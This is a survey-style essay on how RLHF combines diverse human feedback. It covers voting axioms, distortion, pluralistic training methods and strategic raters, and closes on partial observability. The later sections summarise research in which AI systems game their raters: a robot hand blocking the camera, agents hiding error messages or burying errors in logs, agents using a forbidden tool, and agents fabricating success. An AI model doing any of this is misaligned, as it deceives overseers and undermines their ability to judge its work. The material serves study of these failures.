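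The result is defensible because everyone ranks the practical answer first or second, while 40% rank the warm one last. If each step down a person's ranking reduces their benefit by the same amount, B also has the highest average benefit. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that this preference for broadly acceptable options may help explain why chatbots often feel like a "safe average", even without explicit safety training.

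Borda's rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% who prefer the warm answer (A) falsely claimed to like the practical one (B) least, B's total would fall to 0.8, C's would rise to 1.0, and A would win with 1.2. Contractors paid by the comparison have little reason to misreport their preferences, but an organised group of users might do so to change a chatbot's politics.

### Which voting principles it breaks

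Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their preferences, judges voting rules by whether they satisfy certain principles, called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested the standard method against two of them:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers A to B, A must rank higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method must produce that ranking.

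The presentation example breaks the second principle, because majorities prefer A to both B and C, and B to C, but the reward model ranks B first. The reward model can't break the first principle as long as it can give any answer any score, because if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer also wins more comparisons in total.

Ge and colleagues show that both principles can fail when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, such as warmth and practical detail. Suppose 60% of raters like both features but care more about detail, while the other 40% care only about having less warmth. They rank three answers. The first has 2 units of warmth and 1 of detail, the second has 1 of each, and the third has neither. The 60% rank them in that order, and the 40% rank them in reverse.

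If we add a fourth answer that is slightly less warm than the third and more detailed by the same amount, everyone prefers it to the third, one group because it is more detailed and the other because it is less warm. But the best-fitting weights are about 0.2 for warmth and 0.1 for detail, so the fourth answer gets the lower score. The model has only two weights, and fitting sets them to match the larger differences between the other answers.

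Real reward models are far more flexible, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the failure can persist with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of limited size. The paper's examples become more contrived as the model becomes more flexible. The polynomial example needs eight answers in very particular positions for degree 2, and 112 for degree 10. The paper also shows that linear rewards do satisfy Pareto optimality under idealised conditions, which include comparisons that evenly cover all directions of difference between answers, though majority consistency can fail even then.

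Unanimity is also rare in a large group. If 100 people all prefer the same answer but each misclicks 1% of the time, all 100 labels will match only 37% of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore think the principle matters more when the "voters" are a few written rules, such as being helpful and avoiding toxic language. Violating the principle then means giving the higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

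Ge and colleagues designed a rule for linear rewards that satisfies both principles, but it assumes that a linear reward can represent every rater's ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that assumption and instead tries to minimise violations of the principles. On a real dataset with labels from individual raters, its linear reward had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry model, so most of them remained. This shows that violations also occur outside constructed examples.

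### How far it can fall short

An axiom can fail without doing much harm, so Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much benefit people can lose. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could have achieved to the average benefit of the trained model. A distortion of 5 means that, in the worst case, people get on average a fifth of the benefit that was possible.

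In their analysis, an answer benefits each person by between 0 and 1, and each person compares answers according to their own Bradley-Terry formula. The gap in benefit is multiplied by a number, also called β but unrelated to the penalty in RLHF, which measures how decisive people are. There is one prompt and an unlimited number of raters. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

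(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is about 5 when β is 10. To see why, suppose that 9% of people gain 1 from answer A and nothing from any other, while 91% gain 0.02 from every answer except A. The 9% practically always choose A, and the others choose against it 55% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The labels look like coin tosses, and nobody could tell from them that A is worth five times as much on average as the rest.

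Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number, or 25 when β is 10. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with β. Suppose almost everyone gains 1 from answer C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B, but one person in 5,000 gains 1 from B and nothing from the others. Raters almost always compare A and B with C, and hardly ever with each other. B wins about 25 in 100,000 of its comparisons with C, mostly because of the few people who prefer it, while A wins about 22. The reward model therefore scores B above A.

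This is harmless if the chatbot can learn to give answer C. But if the starting model almost never gives that answer, the penalty keeps it rare, which leaves A and B. Training then favors B, which is worth 1/500 as much as A on average. If raters had compared A and B directly, they would have preferred A about 73% of the time.

These results are worst cases and don't measure how much benefit real users lose. The exponential result also depends on raters comparing answers that the starting model would almost never give. Developers often have raters compare the model's own answers instead, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. They show that a different training method, which looks for a mix of answers that no alternative beats on average, always achieves the best possible guarantee.

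### In defence of pooling

Many disagreements are mistakes. Ge and colleagues note that the standard method fits a well-established approach that treats people's answers as noisy estimates of one truth. If raters disagree about whether a chatbot added up a bill correctly, the developer should combine their answers and has no reason to preserve the minority view. Slips and contradictions within a single rater's answers also make raters seem to disagree with each other more than they do.

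Pooling may also follow the majority more often than the Borda example suggests. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency when a single rater labels each comparison, as is common in practice. But the recorded majority on each pair is then one rater's opinion, which most people may not share.

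It isn't obvious that strong feelings should count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A few users who desperately want instructions for making a weapon shouldn't outweigh many who mildly object. Giving each person one vote at least limits the influence of fanatics and people who exaggerate.

Every alternative has flaws too. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) starts from the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while respecting unanimity, ignoring irrelevant options and preventing any one person from dictating the result. Borda's rule does not ignore irrelevant options, which is why the blunt answer could change the winner. *AI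 Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) adds Amartya Sen's theorem that a rule that respects unanimity can guarantee at most one person the final say over their own private matters.

Some questions also need one answer for everybody. If a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison to users who approve of such answers and refuses everyone else, it offers no protection. Developers often settle such cases with a fixed policy, such as refusing if any group of users thinks the model should, or asking for clarification when a request is unclear. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges used to evaluate chatbots unduly penalise models for following these policies, because the judges pick a clear winner even where people are divided.

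The need for a common standard doesn't justify the one that pooling produces. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule for combining preferences, not the preferences of society. A developer could publish a policy on poisons and let people object to it. With pooled labels, the policy depends partly on who signed up for the work and which answers they saw, and few developers publish this information.

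## Training methods that keep disagreement in view

Developers don't have to pool feedback, and the alternatives can produce quite different chatbots from the same people's feedback. Suppose a user writes that they are overweight and get out of breath on the stairs, and asks whether to worry. A chatbot could answer bluntly that their weight is straining their heart and that they must see a doctor and lose weight. It could also answer gently that breathlessness has many causes, that nobody is to blame, and that a doctor should take a look.

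Suppose 80% of raters like directness, while the other 20% are tired of being lectured about their weight. The table shows how much each answer benefits each group, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Larger group (80%) | Smaller group (20%) | Average | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Gentle | 6 | 7 | 6.2 | 6 |

Averaging the scores picks the blunt answer. The max-min rule, which maximises the benefit to the worst-served group, picks the gentle one. Personalisation gives each group its favourite, for an average score of 7.8. A standard reward model learns only that the blunt answer wins 80% of comparisons, because the data don't record the smaller group's score of 2.

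The result of averaging also depends on which raters the developer includes. If the larger group made up 70% of raters instead of 80%, the gentle answer would win by 6.3 to 6.2.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, uses the same anonymous comparisons as standard RLHF. The difference is in the output. For each answer, the reward model gives a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which stands for how much the score varies with things the model can't see, such as who is judging. The chance of a preference is then

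P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts both numbers to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. A second version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two opposed camps, which a bell curve can't.

Ideally, the blunt health answer would get a mean score of 6.8 with a standard deviation of 2.4, and the gentle one a mean of 6.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers read the answers with wide spreads to see what people disagree about. Developers can also train the chatbot on a low percentile of the scores instead of the mean. At the 1st percentile, the blunt answer scores 2 and the gentle one 6, so training favors the gentle one.

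Estimating that spread from comparisons is harder. An 80% win rate could come from a small gap between two answers with narrow spreads or a large gap between two with wide spreads, so the reward model has to estimate the spread from how each answer does against other answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's public dataset, where half of the comparisons concern helpfulness and half harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explain:

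r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within an answer)

With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two together. The lower combined figure showed that the method could detect that something was missing without being told what it was. The other version gave lower values in the same pattern (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so a single r² is hard to interpret without another to compare it with.

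On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the standard reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The two distributional models did so 30.5% and 32.1% of the time when the researchers used their mean scores, and 20.3% and 13.4% of the time when they used the 1st percentile. With the 1st percentile, the first model's accuracy at predicting which answer raters found more helpful fell by two points, and the second's stayed the same.

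The hidden difference in this test was between two written instructions. Two groups of people who read the same instruction but want different things may be harder to detect. Careless ratings also widen the spread of an answer's score, so the spread reflects mistakes as well as differences in values. Training on the 1st percentile can let any group larger than 1% of raters veto an answer, whatever the group's reasons.

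### Choosing a jury

A developer who knows something about the raters can decide openly whose judgement counts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) starts from a dataset that records who gave each label and some of that person's characteristics. The developer sets the jury's composition by assigning seats to people with chosen characteristics. A model predicts how each individual rater would judge a new example. The system draws many juries that fit this composition, averages the predictions within each jury, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

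The blunt health answer wins 6.8 to 6.2 when the larger group has eight seats and the smaller group has two. A developer might argue that people who have struggled with their weight should have half the seats, because the answer is for them. If they do, the gentle answer wins 6.5 to 5.

Gordon and colleagues designed this method for classification, such as deciding whether to accept a comment. To train a chatbot with it, a developer would have to use the jury's verdict as the reward. The method also needs enough labels from each person to predict their judgement, and someone has to decide which characteristics to use when choosing jurors. If the dataset records age and sex but not weight, the developer can't select the people who matter most in this case.

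### Raising the reward of the worst-served group

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, removes the need to allocate seats. The method maximises the benefit of whoever is worst off, as Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer needs a separate reward function for each group, then trains the chatbot to make the lowest of the groups' rewards as high as possible.

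In the health case, max-min protects the smaller group but gives the larger one a moderately worse result. The rule doesn't account for group size, however. If only 1% of raters disliked bluntness, max-min would still select the gentle answer, even though the average benefit would fall from 7.9 to 6.0.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the gaps between a group's scores affect its predicted choices, so comparisons can't show whether one group is worse off than another. Adding 10 points to both of the smaller group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but the worst-served group then gets 8 from the blunt answer and 6 from the gentle one, so max-min switches to the blunt answer. The developer has to set a common zero, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting model's usual answer, and the result depends on that decision.

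### A reward for each user

Personalisation means fitting a reward function to one user's comparisons or ratings and using it for that user's chatbot. In the health case, this produces a higher average benefit than any single answer given to everyone, and neither group has to compromise.

Each user provides little data for learning a personal reward. Suppose a user picks the gentler answer 75% of the time. After five comparisons, there is still a 10% chance that they have picked the blunt answer more often. After 15 comparisons the chance falls to about 2%, but that is for a single trait. In the linear models that Kleine Buening and colleagues study, the error bound grows roughly with √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. A reward with ten features therefore needs around ten times as many comparisons per person as a reward with one for the same error bound.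 Developers can add data from similar users, but then they have to define groups again.

Ghafouri and colleagues object that personalisation assumes stable preferences, which many raters don't have. They also distinguish disagreements over values from disagreements over what the question means. If the smaller group preferred the gentle answer only because they took "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive, fitting a separate reward would preserve a misunderstanding that a clearer instruction could remove. Asking the same question again won't reveal the misunderstanding, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking raters how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether a question works differently for different groups.

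Personalisation can also reinforce a user's biases. Suppose a user who is short of breath most wants to hear that it is probably just the heat. A reward model trained on that user's ratings will favour this answer, and unlike a pooled reward model, it is not trained on ratings from people who would have found the answer reckless.

A developer could reply by applying one standard to facts and personalising only the tone. That works for the two answers above, since both send the user to a doctor. But the line between facts and tone is not always clear. "Breathlessness has many causes" is true and kind, but it will give some readers a reason to put off the appointment.

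### What happens with real raters

Most of these arguments rest on theory or constructed cases. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained models on them in different ways. An uncensored model wrote answers to prompts about gender, sometimes after being told, for example, to answer as a believer in patriarchy. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, and about three people rated each answer.

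The raters' backgrounds made some difference. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, but this is a difference in odds. If 30% of women called an answer toxic, about 26% of men would. Black raters had 44% higher odds than white raters of giving a higher score for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train seven open models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of data from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for those trained on white raters' ratings than on Black raters'.

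These last two results show that models trained on ratings from liberal or white raters came closer to GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness. They don't show that those raters are better judges of it. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the automatic scores 85% of the time, but two people can't represent all the groups in the study.

People within each group also disagreed about toxicity. Their agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A method that fits one reward to "women" or "conservatives" therefore combines ratings from people who disagree a great deal.

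How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used:

| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating at random | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, and that preserving it reduces toxicity 53% more than majority voting. The first conclusion may be too strong, because averaging did almost as well as keeping all three ratings, even though it reduces them to one number. Majority voting did hardly better than picking a rater at random, perhaps because three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings, and the researchers broke ties at random. The full-agreement set was also much smaller than the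 others. The experiment is a good reason not to throw ratings away, but it didn't measure whether the people in the minority liked the resulting model better.

Toxicity fell slightly more with finer rating scales, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with a yes-or-no scale. But the researchers created both shorter scales by converting the five-point ratings, and the yes-or-no version left out everyone who had answered "neutral", which meant less training data.

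A simpler way to keep disagreement visible is to let people accept more than one answer. In the health case, the larger group might accept both answers and the smaller group only the gentle one, so everybody would accept the gentle one. When Chua and colleagues asked Malaysian raters which of three answers were acceptable, the first came top for 57 of the 107 prompts and the third for only 14. But a majority of raters accepted the first for 79 prompts and the third for 73. The third answer was therefore a common second choice, which can't be seen by counting only the winners. Chua and colleagues didn't train a model on these judgements, so it isn't yet known whether doing so would produce a better one.

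None of these methods can recover a preference for an answer that raters never saw. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the preferences of 21 leading language models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. If a developer shows raters two similar answers from such models, even a perfect record of who chose which answer will leave out most of what people disagree about.

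### Raters who exaggerate

If a training method accounts for how strongly people feel, they have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose raters in the health case score each answer's benefit from 0 to 10, and the developer averages the scores. If only the smaller group exaggerates, giving the blunt answer 0 and the gentle one 10, the gentle answer wins by 6.8 to 6.4. The larger group can respond by giving the blunt answer 10 and the gentle one 0, and the blunt answer then wins by 8 to 2. When everyone exaggerates as much as the scale allows, averaging picks the same answer as a majority vote.

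Comparisons don't prevent this. The Bradley-Terry model treats consistency as strength of preference, so a rater can exaggerate by never wavering.

The larger group can use the same trick under max-min by claiming that the gentle answer is worth 0 to it. The worst-served group then appears to get 2 from the blunt answer and 0 from the gentle one, so the blunt answer wins. The larger group gains 2 points and the smaller one loses 5. Full personalisation is safer here, because users who misreport their preferences make only their own chatbot worse.

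Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that both max-min and a method based on averages reward raters who misreport their preferences. Under the averaging method, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost as bad as possible for everyone else. In their example, the rater pretends to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody but appears in the answer the rater wants. Similarly, someone who wanted a gentle answer might claim to care about bullet points because that answer had them.

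A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, such a method achieves only 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, that is a tenth. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting. With three or more possible outcomes, a deterministic rule that nobody can manipulate must always follow the same person. If that person loves an answer that is worthless to everyone else, and everyone likes another answer nearly as much as their own favourite, the rule loses almost all of the possible benefit. The limit also applies to methods that choose by lottery.

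Their remedy is to estimate how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then take the median for each feature. In the health case, people in the larger group value the blunt answer 2 points more than the gentle one, and people in the smaller group value it 5 points less. The median person is in the larger group, so the result is +2. If the smaller group claimed −500 instead of −5, the median wouldn't move. Raters can still manipulate the result somewhat because the values are estimated from a limited number of comparisons, but the most a rater can gain halves when each rater makes four times as many.

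This requires rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and a chatbot whose features the developer can adjust independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the method approaches the best average benefit as raters and comparisons increase. This result depends on the median being close to the average, which is reasonable when preferences spread evenly around the middle but fails for lopsided groups. With a 70–30 split in the health case, the average slightly favours the gentle answer while the median favours the blunt one, and adding raters won't close the gap. The median then protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, including those who are telling the truth.

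### Choosing the rule

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, by Conitzer and colleagues, treats the way a developer combines feedback as a normative decision. The health case shows why, because averaging, max-min and personalisation give different results from the same scores. Measuring the scores better couldn't settle which method to use.

Choosing the blunt answer gives 80% of people 2 more points and takes 5 from the other 20%. Averaging favours the blunt answer, because the weighted gain of 1.6 points is larger than the weighted loss of 1. Under max-min, no gain to the better served can justify leaving the worst served further behind. Personalisation avoids the trade-off and is based on the view that people should get the answers they prefer. These are positions in an old argument about fairness, and a developer takes one by choosing a training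 method, even if nobody in the company has discussed it.

One response is to stop adjusting the chatbot to different raters and publish a single standard for it. People can read the standard, object to it and check whether the chatbot follows it, which is hard to do with a thousand private reward functions. Individual raters can't shift the standard by exaggerating, and it works for new users who have rated nothing. The standard can also forbid the chatbot from telling the breathless user that heat is the only cause, even if the user wants to hear that.

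Ali and colleagues criticise Constitutional AI, in which an AI model applies principles that developers have written, for bypassing human disagreement and risking a narrow set of values. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, tried to avoid leaving the choice of principles to developers alone. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals, and the researchers trained a model on a constitution based on the results.

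A vote on principles also needs a rule for combining the votes. Suppose 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one approve of "tell people hard truths directly", while 75% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one approve of "state health risks plainly, without blame". The first principle has more support overall, by 78% to 74%. If the developer instead multiplies the two groups' approval rates, so that a principle needs support from both, the second wins by 0.53 to 0.27.

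The second principle could also lead to an answer that neither group was offered, one that states the risk to the heart as plainly as the blunt answer but leaves out the lecture. If both groups rated it 7, it would beat both the blunt and the gentle answer under averaging and under max-min. People drafting principles can find such compromises because they aren't limited to choosing between two existing texts.

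But people often agree on a principle because it is vague. Both groups might endorse "be honest and kind" and still disagree about how to answer the breathless user, since honesty favors one answer and kindness the other. Whoever applies the principle then has to choose between the two answers with no guidance from the vote.

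## When the rater cannot see what the system did

In an experiment described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), raters watched short videos of a simulated robot and picked the clips in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so on a flat screen it appeared to be grasping the object. More raters wouldn't have helped, because they would all have watched from the same angle. The source is a blog post about the same research as the paper that popularised RLHF. It covers the example in a few lines and an animation, and gives no figure for how often the trick worked.

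The robot's raters worked under partial observability, and chatbot users often do too. If a chatbot searches the web before answering, the user can click thumbs up without seeing the pages it found.

### Rating what probably happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe this mathematically. The system acts and leaves a full record of what happened, but the rater sees only part of it. From that part the rater forms a belief, which gives a probability to each full record that could lie behind it. The rater then judges by the average:

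believed value = sum over possible records of (probability of the record, given what the rater sees) × (true value of the record)

The rater's comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with the value the rater believes each behaviour has in place of its true value. The reward model therefore learns these believed values, and training favours whatever raises them.

Suppose an AI agent installs software and succeeds in 60% of runs. A success is worth 1 to the user and a failure 0. If the agent leaves all messages in the log, the rater can see which runs succeeded, and the ratings average 0.6. If it discards the messages, the rater sees no errors, assumes a 90% chance of success, and rates every run 0.9. Training on these ratings therefore favours discarding the messages, although the software works no more often.

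An agent that never tried to install anything would also earn the 0.9, and one of the simulated agents in the paper learned not to try. In that simulation, the software package installed silently by default, and the simulated rater was fairly sure that an empty log meant success.

The system gains from discarding messages because raters trust a silent log too much. A rater who knew that 60% of installations succeed would rate the silent log 0.6, and the system would gain nothing by discarding every message. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the system behaves would give correct ratings on average without seeing anything. But training keeps changing the system, so a rater's knowledge of an earlier version can mislead them about the current one.

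### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater's belief can be too favourable or not favourable enough. Lang and colleagues call the amount by which the believed value exceeds the true value the overestimation error, and the amount by which it falls short the underestimation error. Averaged over many runs,

average rating = average true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

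The rater overestimates the silent agent's failed runs (40% of the total) by 0.9 and underestimates its successful runs (60%) by 0.1. The average rating is therefore 0.6 + 0.36 − 0.06, or 0.9.

A system shows deceptive inflation relative to another system if raters overestimate it more and also rate it higher. The silent agent shows it relative to the agent that reports its errors. The definition concerns the effect on the rater, so the system doesn't have to intend anything.

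Overjustification occurs when raters underestimate one system less than another, but its true value is lower. The system gives up some of its value to show raters how good it is. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Suppose the installer prints only errors, and a distrustful rater thinks an empty log means success 20% of the time. The agent's work is worth 0.6 to the user, but the rater scores it at 0.12. A detailed log would prove each success, but having to read it makes that success worth 30% less to the user. Detailed logs raise the agent's score to 0.42, so training favours them, even though they reduce the value to the user from 0.6 to 0.42.

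The central theorem concerns cases where the truly best system doesn't get the highest ratings and the highest-rated system isn't truly best. The system that RLHF favours must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best one. This follows from the formula above, because the favoured system has a higher average rating but a lower true value, so raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less than the best one.

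The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always look the same to the rater. It also assumes that raters apply their beliefs consistently, though real raters are less consistent. It shows what form the failure takes, but not how common or how large it is.

Making raters more suspicious doesn't reliably help. In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a package called CUDA, with or without a command that discards error messages. If raters consider a hidden failure twice as bad as a visible one, training rewards hiding errors unless raters think an empty log is at least 50% likely to conceal a failure. But in one simulation the CUDA installation had only a 10% chance of success, so the best choice was to stop after the driver, which was worth 1. The rater was 90% sure that the resulting empty log hid a failure,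 and so valued stopping at −4.4. Training therefore favoured attempting the installation with error messages visible, which was worth −2.5 on average.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

Standard RLHF treats a rating as if the rater had seen everything the system did. A developer who has the full records and knows what the rater believed can sometimes interpret the rating more accurately.

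Suppose a hidden failure is worth −1 to the user, because nobody will fix it. A rater who is 90% sure of success gives the silent log 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. If the developer knows that a success is worth 1, they can calculate the value of a hidden failure from that score as (0.8 − 0.9) / 0.1, or −1. Under this reward, the silent agent averages 0.2 on the full records and the honest one averages 0.6.

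That calculation assumed that a silent success is worth as much as a visible one. Without this assumption, the developer has one rating and two unknown values. A silent success worth 1 and a hidden failure worth −1 fit the rating, but so do values of 0.8 and 0.8, or 0 and 8. The last pair would make hiding a failure the best thing the agent could do. More comparisons can't rule out that pair, because both outcomes always leave the same empty log.

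Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the rater's feedback leaves undetermined. It is the set of changes to the records' values that average to zero under each of the rater's beliefs and that the developer could still write as a sum of rewards for individual states. Changing the two values from 1 and −1 to 0.8 and 0.8 is one such change, since 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0. The developer can recover the true values, up to a constant added to all of them, exactly when the only such change is zero. Sometimes the developer can get the missing values from runs that the rater can tell apart. Otherwise, the developer needs a further assumption or has to show the rater something different.

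The researchers tried the correction in four simulated cases, giving the learning method the simulated rater's exact beliefs. Standard RLHF chose the wrong action in all four, and the corrected version chose the right one in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ambiguity remained.

They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the values. The error can still be many times larger than the mistake. If the developer in the example thought the rater's belief was 85% instead of 90%, a hidden failure would seem to be worth −0.33 instead of −1. At 80% it would seem to be worth 0, the same as an honest failure.

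Real raters' beliefs are much harder to determine. Nobody who reads a log assigns probabilities to every sequence of events that could have produced it, and two raters may trust the same system to different degrees. Ratings alone don't reveal these beliefs, because a high rating for a silent log could mean that the rater expects success or that they don't much mind failure. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this problem for behaviour in general.

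A more realistic approach, by Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, is to model beliefs about a few features that people care about. For code, these might be validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security holes. Suppose raters see four pieces of code, and the only security hole among them goes unnoticed. Their ratings will be the same whatever they think of security holes, so a reward that pays for holes fits the data perfectly. Adding a fifth piece with a hole that raters do notice shows how much they dislike holes, and the developer can then mark down the one they missed. (The raters here can see all the code and lack only the skill to judge it, but the calculation is the same.)

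This works only if the developer has another way to find the holes and knows which ones the raters missed. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might be rich enough to stand in for people's features and beliefs, so nobody would have to list them. They present this as a preliminary proposal for others to test.

### Agents with long records

An AI agent that works for hours can leave a record far longer than the answer it delivers. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to agents judged mainly on their results. In its analysis, a worse agent can beat a better one only if the judging errs in its favour by at least as much as its work falls short of the better agent's.

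In one experiment, agents had to answer questions by searching, but they also had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. Training rewarded only success at the task, and a rater who saw only the answers would have given the same reward. Small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters used the forbidden tool less than 1% of the time before training and nearly always afterwards. The researchers deliberately included the tool to tempt the models, and no person rated the runs, so this isn't an estimate of how often human feedback leads to cheating.

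More realistic runs also contain hidden damage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 such runs from software engineering, computer use and science, and classified 6,967 mistakes. In some runs that counted as solved, the agent had deleted data, corrupted systems or fabricated its success.

Many agents write a summary of their own work when they finish, so the rater's evidence comes partly from the system being rated. The 2024 theory does not account for this, because it assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened.

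### Does it help to show raters more?

The obvious solution is to show raters everything, which is why Casper and colleagues classed partial observability as a tractable problem. For the robot hand, OpenAI added thick white lines to the image so that people could judge depth, and says this dealt with the problem.

Letting the evaluator see the outcome before giving feedback also worked in a simulated shop. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on feedback given right after the conversation, and another on feedback given after the evaluator had also seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. The evaluator in training was an AI model, but 200 people then each tried one of the two assistants.

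| Result for the people who used it | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after buyers learned whether the product met their needs | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit from the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer couldn't have told from the ratings which one was misleading the raters.

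In both cases raters lacked a single fact and somebody knew which one, but in a long record of an agent's actions, nobody knows in advance which line matters. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions. Grouping the steps into summaries shortened the lists but could hide the errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports that an improved display raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. It also cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking agents' work instead of reviewing all of it.

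In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who saw an agent's work as a structured workflow recalled 94% of its main steps, while those who read a chat log recalled 78%. The workflow most clearly helped people catch errors when the errors were visible in its structure.

Even a complete record helps only if someone acts on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which studied AI agents rather than human raters, 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure happened, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence.

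In the installation example, suppose the rater now gets the full log, which runs to thousands of lines, and the agent can bury an error in the middle instead of deleting it. A rater who finds no error still assumes a 90% chance of success. If raters find half of the buried errors, an agent that buries them scores 0.72 on average, while one that announces every result in the first line scores 0.6. Raters would have to find more than five in six buried errors for the open agent to score higher.

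Raters would not need to find as many buried errors if they punished concealment. If a buried error that they discover gets −1 instead of 0, the agent scores better by being open about its errors once raters find about 40% of the buried ones. Li and colleagues, in the study with the forbidden tool, prove a condition of this kind, that the expected penalty for deception must exceed the gain from it. But a penalty that applies only to the errors raters find also gives the agent a reason to hide errors better.

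## When the work is too difficult for the rater to judge

A rater can miss an error even when they can see all of the work. Suppose someone has the full code of a program that plans delivery routes and ten minutes to check it. They try it on three small maps, get sensible routes and approve it. But the program sends vans the wrong way down one-way streets, and none of the three maps had one.

How often a rater approves a model's work depends on both how often it is right and how often its mistakes slip through:

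approval rate = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Suppose 30% of the programs a model writes are correct, and the rater approves 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 52%. If the model learns to get 40% of the programs right, approval rises to 56%. If it still gets only 30% right but learns to hide its errors well enough that the rater approves 50% of the wrong programs, approval rises to 59%.

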